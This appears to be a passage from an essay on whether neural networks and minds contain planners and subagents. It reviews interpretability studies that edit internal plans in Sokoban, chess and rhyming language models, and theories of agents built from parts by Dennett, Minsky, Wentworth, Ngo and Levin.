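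A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested the effect of changing the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network would normally take, and a long one. They then edited the numbers for certain squares, adding the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The edits concerned the player's route in 200 levels and a box's route in another 200. Each set was made from 25 original levels by rotating and reflecting them. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

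| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns of about the same strength worked much less often. Their success rates for the player's route varied widely from one set of patterns to another, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. But the real patterns worked nearly every time in these levels, which is hard to explain unless the network uses them to determine where to go. During training, the network also began to benefit from extra computing time at about the point when these representations became clear.

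This is good evidence against a table of stored moves. The network also formed plans in levels unlike those it had practised on, with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared. It is weaker evidence for Wentworth's kind of structure. The edits changed the network's plan, but its goal was still to get the boxes onto the targets. Nobody showed that a separate part of the network represents this goal, or that the network could search for a way to achieve a different one. The evidence that it evaluates routes before choosing comes mainly from looking at examples. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network playing a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

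### Looking ahead in chess

The Sokoban study followed work on chess by Erik Jenner and colleagues, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied the network that proposes moves for the chess program Leela and asked whether it looks ahead or relies on rules of thumb about the present position. They chose difficult puzzles with a single best sequence of moves, where rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough.

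Their main method was activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another run to see how the output changes. Patching had unusually large effects at the squares where later moves of the solution would land, so the network's choice of its first move depended on information about moves it had not yet made. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

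*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also found evidence that the network considers more than one line of play, though its look-ahead varies a lot between positions. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the look-ahead can work properly on a puzzle and still not determine the move, because habits learned in training override it. So we can't infer how often a planning mechanism controls a network's behaviour just from finding it there.

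### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it isn't obvious that it needs to plan. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed rhyming couplets, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes what they found. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and a representation of "rabbit" was active before it wrote this second line. When the researchers changed that representation, the model ended the line with a different word and also changed the words leading up to it.

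The change to the earlier words is important. Hanna and Ameisen point out that many future outputs of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on are predictable, although counting in twos requires no planning. They therefore set two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next with or without that representation, so this meets only the first condition.

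In their simplest test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", it must already represent the word "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The two smallest always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. Switching off its representations of the planned word made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, making these representations five times as strong made "an" much more likely, while strengthening random ones did not help.

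The same models did much less planning in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen steered them towards a new rhyme by editing their representation of the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. The larger models then used the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for their usual rhymes. But the words before the rhyme didn't help lead to it. The models were just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the words of their original line as after the words they wrote under the edit. They seemed to start the second line with little information about how it would end, and to retrieve the rhyme sound as the end approached.

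Other results from 2026 differ, partly because the studies tested different things. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where the information about a rhyme is located when the model uses it. If the first line ends in "fright", a model could encode the "-ight" sound at the line break and use that to write the next line, or it could keep retrieving the information from "fright" as it writes.

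Ma and Rui found that probes could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, almost never switched, but they did when Ma and Rui changed the activity at the rhyming word itself. In those other models, the information at the line break was readable but had almost no effect on the rhyme.

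In Gemma, five attention heads (components that copy information from one word to another) accounted for most of the effect. Changing only what they carried from the rhyming word to the line break switched the rhyme 57 per cent of the time. The experiment used only five pairs of couplets, so the percentages are rough. It also measured whether the model switched to the other rhyme, which it could do by storing a sound without choosing a word. Anthropic's result for Claude is stronger evidence that the model had chosen a word, because the representation was of a particular word and the line changed to suit it.

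### A vast collection of shallow circuits

Language models may be able to do so much without being agents inside. According to an argument from March 2026, they are collections of shallow circuits, each a short computation that handles one small kind of problem. A model can fit in an enormous number of circuits because they share neurons, and it can combine them because the output of one can be the input of another. The whole works rather like a lookup table with circuits in place of rows.

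The circuits have to be shallow because a model does a fixed amount of work for each token. In the language model GPT-3, for example, a typical step adds up 12,288 products, which takes 14 rounds if the computer adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. The network performs a few hundred such steps in sequence and then has to produce a token, however hard the problem is. This leaves little room for a long search within a single pass. The argument also fits a pattern its proponent saw in models of the time, which often tried one strategy after another and seldom used the details of a failure to work out a better one.

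A language model can't be a literal lookup table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token texts, far more than the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model. Comparing a language model to a table therefore only makes sense if the table's entries are shallow rules that each cover many cases. Altair's length limit doesn't exclude a collection of such rules. If shallow circuits can perform well in a wide enough range of environments, they are a much better counterexample to his claim than a literal lookup table.

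Critics replied that people also rely on short-term memory and rules of thumb, and that simple mechanisms can produce impressive reasoning when many thoughts build on one another. Models can do something similar by writing out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them many passes instead of one. The argument's proponent accepted that this complicates the picture, but suggested that a single token is a narrow channel for passing on a plan because it carries only about ten bits. Another reader answered that the channel is much wider, because later passes can also read much of the internal activity from earlier ones.

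The argument also suggested that if every circuit is harmless, the model should be too, and that developers might be able to check or remove the circuits one by one. A reader objected that any program can be built out of logic gates. No single gate plans anything, but the delivery robot's planner could run on a computer made entirely of gates. Showing that the parts are shallow therefore doesn't settle whether together they form an agent.

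*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) claims that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, how rare a task is should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. One could test this by slightly altering the rules of chess, which should worsen a model's play more than a person's. The theory is hard to refute without a measure of similarity, because one can always explain a success by claiming that the training data contained something similar enough.

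Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think it is a mistake to look for one kind of mechanism, because models memorise passages and rely on shallow correlations but also learn compact rules. In grokking, for example, a network appears to only memorise its training examples for a long time, then suddenly starts to get new examples right. Its internal complexity usually falls as this happens, as though it had replaced a long list of cases with a short rule. *Against LLM Reductionism* also cites evidence that language models can learn general algorithms. On this view, researchers have to find out which mechanism a model is using for each task.

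### Plans without a general planner

The editing experiments support this piecemeal view. They show that some networks represent future events, such as a push or a rhyme, and that these representations help cause what the networks do next. The bacterium's chemistry contains no such representations. The theorems about world models do not establish this much, since they concern only an agent's choices.

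A network can plan in one task and not in another. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing "a" or "an" and for rhyming, and they suggest that a model first learns to plan in tasks where planning is common in its training and does most to reduce its errors. Planning of this kind is quite different from a general search process that can be given many different goals. A model could have thousands of these small planning mechanisms without a single goal that they all serve.

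Their results don't set a limit on what larger models can do, because planning increased with size among the models they tested. They also suggest that training a model on the consequences of its own outputs may favour planning more than training it to predict other people's text does.

To find a general planner with a fixed goal, researchers would need a different experiment. In Sokoban, they would have to find the network's representation of the goal, change it so that the boxes belonged somewhere else, and see whether the network found new routes in levels it had never seen. In a language model, they would have to change one representation and find that the model's plans shifted to suit the new goal across many unrelated tasks. As a possible first step, Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broad action, such as refusing a request or recommending a product, and tracing back what caused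 it.

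## How one agent can be made of many parts with different aims

The small planning mechanisms in a language model don't have to serve the same goal. A person also has many parts, yet usually does one thing at a time. Some theories explain this by treating the parts as agents too, each with its own job or desire. But a small agent inside the head may be just as puzzling as the person it is supposed to explain.

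### Smaller minds with simpler jobs

Suppose a person sees a tree because a little man in the brain, a homunculus, inspects the signals from the eyes. As Nizami points out, the homunculus would need a brain of its own, which would contain another homunculus, and so on for ever.

Daniel Dennett proposed a way to stop this regress in 1978, and in *Competition in the brain* (2008) he still thinks it is basically right. A programmer who wants a computer to understand English divides the job among subsystems that remember, evaluate and so on. Each subsystem is a homunculus, but is less clever than the whole. The programmer keeps dividing until the remaining jobs are as simple as picking the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do.

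The delivery robot has to compare the bridge's score of 5 with the ferry's score of 4. In binary these are 101 and 100, and the larger number is the one with a 1 at the first place where they differ. Two switches in a row can detect whether that is the bridge's score. One closes if the bridge's digit at that place is 1, the other closes if the ferry's is 0, and current flows only if both are closed. Each switch responds only to a digit and has no information about rivers or parcels.

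*The World of Blocks*, a chapter of Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986), explains how a child builds a tower by dividing the task among simple agents. An agent called Builder gets help from simpler ones, such as Add, Find and Grasp. Minsky insists that none of them may be intelligent, or the theory would resemble a famous nineteenth-century chess machine that had a person hidden inside. Builder seems from the outside to know how to build towers, but it contains only "a few switches" that turn each other on and off, and its skill comes from how they are connected.

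This answer works only if someone keeps dividing the parts until none of them has goals. Find must not choose a block that is holding up the tower, so it has to interpret the scene in light of what the child is doing. Until someone explains how simpler parts could do this, Find is still a little man inside the child's head. The robot's prediction step would have the same problem if its world model were anything harder to explain than a few stored numbers.

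Dennett originally imagined the homunculi as a cooperative committee, like the parts of a computer, which all get the power they need. He later came to think that neurons compete for energy and raw materials, and that the winners are those that gain influence in their networks. He still thinks a machine could replace a neuron. But if the parts compete, describing how they divide the work doesn't explain what the whole is trying to do.

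In *Conflict*, a later chapter, Minsky suggests that a conflict between agents weakens the agent above them. Suppose a tower is tall enough for Wrecker, whose aim is to knock towers down, but not for Builder, whose aim is to make it taller. The longer they conflict, the weaker their superior, Play-with-Blocks, becomes against rivals such as Play-with-Dolls. If the conflict continues, Play itself weakens, and Eat or Sleep may take over. Minsky calls this the Principle of Non-Compromise in the book's *Glossary of Terms*. The conflict ends without a judge when the child goes off to have lunch, but we can't tell from the principle what the child as a whole wanted.

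### Two owners who must agree

Wentworth gave a more precise account of such a whole in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He considered a committee that accepts a trade only if no member objects. Suppose Ann and Ben jointly own a business, and each can veto swapping it for another. The three businesses available are worth different amounts to them:

| Business | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
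| Café | 2 | 2 |
| Bar | 3 | 1 |
| Hotel | 3.5 | 1.5 |

If they own the café, they keep it, because Ben would lose from either swap. If they own the bar, they swap it for the hotel, which is better for both. They won't swap the bar or the hotel for the café, because Ann would lose. So whether they end up with the café or the hotel depends only on which business they owned at the start.

No single utility function describes these choices. Suppose each business had one number, and the pair made a swap exactly when it led to a higher number. The pair refuses to swap the café for the hotel, so the hotel's number can't be higher. It also refuses the reverse swap, so the two numbers must be equal. By the same reasoning, the café's number equals the bar's. The bar and the hotel must then have equal numbers, yet the pair swaps one for the other.

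Inconsistent preferences usually make a trader easy to exploit. Someone who prefers the bar to the café, the hotel to the bar and the café to the hotel will pay a small fee for each swap, so a dealer can repeat the cycle until the trader runs out of money. Ann and Ben can't be exploited this way because they accept a swap only if neither is worse off after the fee, so no series of swaps can return them to the same business with less money. A dealer could charge each of them up to 0.5 to exchange the bar for the hotel, but couldn't get them back to the bar to charge them again.

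Wentworth generalises the example to any preferences that cover finitely many options and contain no cycles. One can always construct a committee that requires unanimous agreement and has those preferences. The smallest number of members it needs is called the dimension of the preferences, which is two for the three businesses.

A reader asked what such a system does when it has neither option yet. If Ann and Ben owned nothing, both would approve of either the café or the bar, so unanimity doesn't determine which they get. Wentworth agreed and said the result depends on internal details that the preferences leave out.

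### Why a market may not act like one buyer

Economists often simplify a market by replacing all its buyers with one imaginary buyer, the representative agent, but this doesn't always work. Suppose apples and loaves cost a dollar each, and two shoppers have ten dollars between them. One spends everything on apples and the other on bread. If the apple-lover has eight of the dollars, the two together buy eight apples and two loaves. If the bread-lover has eight, they buy two apples and eight loaves. Prices and total wealth are the same in both cases, so a single buyer with one favourite basket at those prices would buy the same things both times.

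The difference comes from who has the money, which you can't tell from prices and totals alone. Who has it wouldn't matter if both shoppers spent an extra dollar in the same way. Wentworth argues that a market is like Ann and Ben's business in this respect. The apple-lover won't give six dollars to the bread-lover, so the market never trades one distribution of wealth for another, although it may behave quite differently under each.

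Wentworth attributed the result to economists, but his version is broader than theirs. A reader and a colleague searched the economics literature and found no paper that proves the general result, only one showing that a market's utility function can't take a certain restricted form. The reader thought the general result was original to Wentworth and not too hard to show informally.

### Contracts that turn two owners into one

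Wentworth later decided that he had missed an objection, which he credits to Nate Soares and develops with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Ann and Ben can't be exploited, but they miss out on gains that a contract would give them.

Suppose Ann and Ben will receive one offer. Half the time they will own the bar and be offered the café, and half the time they will own the café and be offered the hotel. Without a contract they refuse either offer, and their business is worth an average of 2.5 to Ann and 1.5 to Ben. If Ann promises not to veto the café and Ben promises not to veto the hotel, the averages rise to 2.75 and 1.75, because each loses something in one case but gains more in the other.

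The contract has to change if the hotel is offered more often. If it is offered three-quarters of the time, accepting every offer would reduce Ben's average from 1.75 to about 1.63. Ann can still promise not to veto a swap from the bar to the café, while Ben agrees only to a lottery, held in advance, with a one-in-three chance of removing his veto on the hotel. They then get the café as often as before, and their one-in-four chance of keeping the bar becomes a one-in-four chance of getting the hotel. Ann's average rises from 2.25 to about 2.38, and Ben's from 1.75 to about 1.88.

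Whatever the result of the lottery, one utility function now fits their choices. If Ben loses his veto, they rank the hotel above the café and the café above the bar. If he keeps it, they rank the café and the hotel equally, and both above the bar. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that parts with different aims have an incentive to merge into a single utility maximiser. They argue that if economists who deny that markets have a representative agent were right, those economists could get rich by arranging the missing contracts.

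The answer may be that the contracts are hard to arrange. Ann and Ben need similar expectations about future offers. They also need a way to enforce the deal after the lottery, such as a court, which two urges in one person don't have. And Ann and Ben must think ahead when they sign, although the model assumes they ignore the future when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge these problems and say their argument isn't rigorous. It applies best where something else, such as a designer or natural selection, can set the parts' preferences in advance.

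### A theory for every scale

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposed in 2025 that a theory of agency should apply at every scale, from the parts of a person to people, companies and countries. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit similarly requires a theory to treat the whole and its parts as the same type of thing. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would fail this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent and can't join a larger group as one.

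The standard way to combine agents is to add up their utilities with weights. Ngo objects that this can be very inflexible. If two people each want as much cake as possible and one has a weight of 0.6, that person gets the whole cake, because every slice adds more to the total when it goes to them. If the weights are equal, the combined agent is indifferent to how the cake is divided. In neither case does it have a reason to divide the cake fairly. The rule that one person cuts and the other chooses works better, and each does best by following it honestly.

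Ngo therefore suggests that parts should bargain over decision procedures instead of outcomes. The whole might use an internal betting market to make predictions, an auction to choose between plans and a vote to settle its values. Its beliefs would then be the market's prices, and its goals would be the result of the vote. In a follow-up, *Well foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds*, he counts a person as coherent if they can settle an inner conflict and stick to the decision when their mood changes. The proposal is still a research programme, because he has not shown that bargaining would lead to these procedures.

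### When every part would accept the whole

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove some results about a simpler model, which represents an agent as a set of probabilities for possible outcomes and treats a high probability as a sign that the agent favours that outcome. This is awkward because it merges wanting with expecting, and people often expect rain without wanting it. They chose this model partly because neural networks learn by raising the logarithm of the probability they give to their training data.

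To combine agents, they multiply the probabilities, with each agent's raised to the power of its weight β:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z,

where *o* is an outcome and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An agent's welfare is the average logarithm of its own probabilities for what happens. It benefits from joining if this average is higher when the whole's probabilities determine the outcome than when its own do.

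Suppose two parts of a person are deciding how to spend an evening, and have equal weight. The numbers are invented, but follow a recipe in the paper:

| Outcome | Film-lover | Music-lover | Whole person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 89.9% | 89.9% | 97.8% |
| Cinema | 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Concert | 0.1% | 10% | 1.1% |

The welfare of both parts rises from −0.33 on their own to −0.20 in the whole. Averaging the percentages instead would have given each part −0.56. Averaging amounts to choosing at random which part takes charge, and Lee and colleagues prove that it can never make some parts better off without making others worse off.

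They also prove that two different parts can't both gain if there are only two possible outcomes. If the parts favour opposite outcomes, both lose. Suppose instead that both favour going out, and one gives it a probability of 60 per cent and the other 90 per cent. The agent they form goes out 79 per cent of the time, which is better for the first part and worse for the second.

The film-lover and the music-lover gain because both mainly favour staying at home, and the combined person does so more often. By this measure, each would be happier still if the person never went out, although each supposedly has a taste for going out. The example is therefore closer to two parts dropping a minor disagreement than to two opponents finding a compromise.

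The paper also shows that some sets of parts can't form a whole that benefits them all, whatever their weights. And although the same definitions apply at every level, an agent may gain by joining a group even if its own parts don't. For example, a person might fit happily into a hard-working team while their desire for sleep goes unmet.

### Cells that share their signals

The cells of a body cooperate more successfully than the members of most coalitions. The biologist Michael Levin defines a self by the goals it can pursue. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he measures a self's size by its "cognitive light cone", the region of space and time in which it can take measurements, have effects and link separate events. A body that spends weeks regrowing a lost part has a larger cone than a bacterium that compares the present with a few seconds ago, even though the body is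 made of cells.

Levin thinks that gap junctions, channels connecting the insides of neighbouring cells, help to explain the difference. A hormone reaches a cell from outside and binds to a receptor. But when a burst of calcium spreads from an injured cell through a gap junction, it appears inside the next cell and, as *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) explains, carries no mark of where it came from. The neighbour reacts as though it had been injured itself. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* concludes that connected cells cooperate because the self has grown, not because they have become less selfish.

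Two thermostats can show how a shared signal might create a joint target. Suppose that at each step, each thermostat heats its own room by half the gap between 20 °C and the average temperature of the two rooms. If the rooms start at 12 and 20 °C, the average is 16 °C, so each room first warms by two degrees. The rooms approach 16 and 24 °C, where the average is 20 °C and the heating stops. Alone, the second thermostat would have left its room at 20 °C. Connecting the sensors replaces each thermostat's target for its own room with a joint target for the average.

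Experiments on planarian flatworms, which can regrow a whole body from a fragment, suggest that something similar happens in tissue. Levin's laboratory cut off the worms' heads and tails, kept the middle pieces for three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions, and then moved them to plain water. About a quarter grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut both heads off these worms, the middle pieces grew two heads again, although the octanol had gone and the worms' DNA was unchanged. Most of the other treated worms looked normal, but when the researchers cut them again, about a quarter of the pieces grew two heads.

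After an injury, the worms grow back with two heads, so the two-headed form has become a target for repair rather than a leftover deformity. Briefly interrupting the signals between cells was enough to change the target, which supports Levin's view that it depends on communication across the tissue. This is weaker evidence for the idea that cells lose track of which cell a signal came from, because a chemical switch that stays in its new position could also preserve the change.

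Levin applies the same reasoning to cancer. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* asks why cells, which descend from organisms that lived and divided alone, ever do anything but form tumours. It describes cancer as a breakdown in what holds a body together. Planarians and salamanders resist cancer, even though they have many cells that can divide and change type.

The computer scientist Richard Watson is interested in how a group gets better at solving problems. In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023), he discusses a simulated social network whose members each try to increase their own utility. Because their interests conflict, they usually settle into an arrangement with less total utility than the best possible one.

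Four friends who make up two couples can get stuck when each decides alone where to spend the evening. Each gets 3 points for being with their partner and 1 point for each of the other two friends who is there. One couple is at a concert and the other is at a football match, so everyone has 3 points. Anyone who switched alone would lose 3 points and gain 2, so nobody moves. If one couple decided together to switch, all four would have 5 points, an improvement that neither partner could reach by switching alone.

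In the simulation, the members also get used to their present arrangements, which slowly strengthens some of their connections. Neural networks can learn by a similar rule. After many disturbances, the simulated network begins to settle into arrangements with a higher total, although no member aims for one. Watson concludes that the ability to solve problems belongs to the history of the whole system, not to its parts.

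Both accounts start with parts that already pursue goals. Levin's cells correct their own internal conditions, and the members of Watson's network maximise utility. The accounts help explain how small agents form larger ones, but they don't explain how the smallest agents arise or how much sharing is enough to form a single agent. Hallgren (2025) writes in *Open Questions In Collective Agency* that no basic theory yet predicts when a collection of parts will become a single agent.

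### Goals in one place and knowledge in another

The parts of an agent need not be agents. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who works on AI and the long-term future, points out that goals, knowledge and the power to act can sit in separate components. Suppose we split the delivery robot between three computers. One stores the scoring rule, another stores the map and makes predictions, and the third turns the wheels when it receives a route. The first has no map, the second has no scoring rule, and the third has neither, but together they deliver parcels.

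The same components can also belong to different agents at different times. Two companies could use the same map computer to compete for the same customers. This makes it harder to say where an agent ends, because its boundary depends on which components are connected, and those connections may last only as long as a single delivery.

It also suggests a different way to build an agent from parts. Ann and Ben's business combines whole agents, since each of them has goals, beliefs and a veto, while the three computers are each only part of an agent. Only the second kind of explanation accounts for an agent without agents at the lower level, as Dennett's answer to the regress requires. Even here the labels depend on the whole, because a scoring rule is just a list of numbers if nothing uses it.

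### Whether subagents explain anything

We may only be restating a conflict when we say that someone who wants cake and also wants to lose weight has a cake-loving part and a dieting part. One reader of "Why Subagents?" noted that if committees can follow any rule, not just unanimity, they can produce almost any pattern of preferences, so the idea of subagents might add nothing. Wentworth agreed that the explanation depends mostly on the rule. Lee and colleagues similarly prove that any agent in their own model can be split into as many different subagents as one likes. They add that these subagents need not match anything a researcher could find inside a neural network.

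*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* describes a vegan, Bob, whose family serves him chicken at Christmas. Whether he eats it or refuses, one of his preferences goes unmet. The essay suggests that this preference persists as guilt and pushes him to make amends, perhaps by donating to an animal charity. This at least goes further than saying he was torn, and one could test it by checking whether people who give in once try harder to make up for it later.

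Another example, from a comment on the essay, shows how easily the failure of such predictions can be explained away. A person with a hangover wants to be productive and may resolve to stop drinking. The desire to have fun tonight gives them no reason to protect their future drinking, so the long-term desire should win in the end. But many people keep drinking for years. The commenter suggests that the desire for fun may not be entirely short-sighted and can become part of how people see themselves. That may be true, but subagents explain little if we can revise them whenever they give the wrong answer.

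Subagents explain a conflict when we can identify them without relying on the conflict. Ann and Ben pass this test, because we could ask each of them separately what the hotel is worth, or buy Ben out and predict that the business will then change hands. In a brain or a trained network, researchers would need to find a part that keeps pursuing its own target when they disable its rival. Wentworth would like to know whether bacteria contain such parts. *E. coli* has different receptors for serine and aspartate, but both kinds act on the same supply of CheA, which responds to their combined effect. A cell between the two foods can therefore resolve the conflict by something closer to addition than to negotiation between a part that seeks serine and a part that seeks aspartate.
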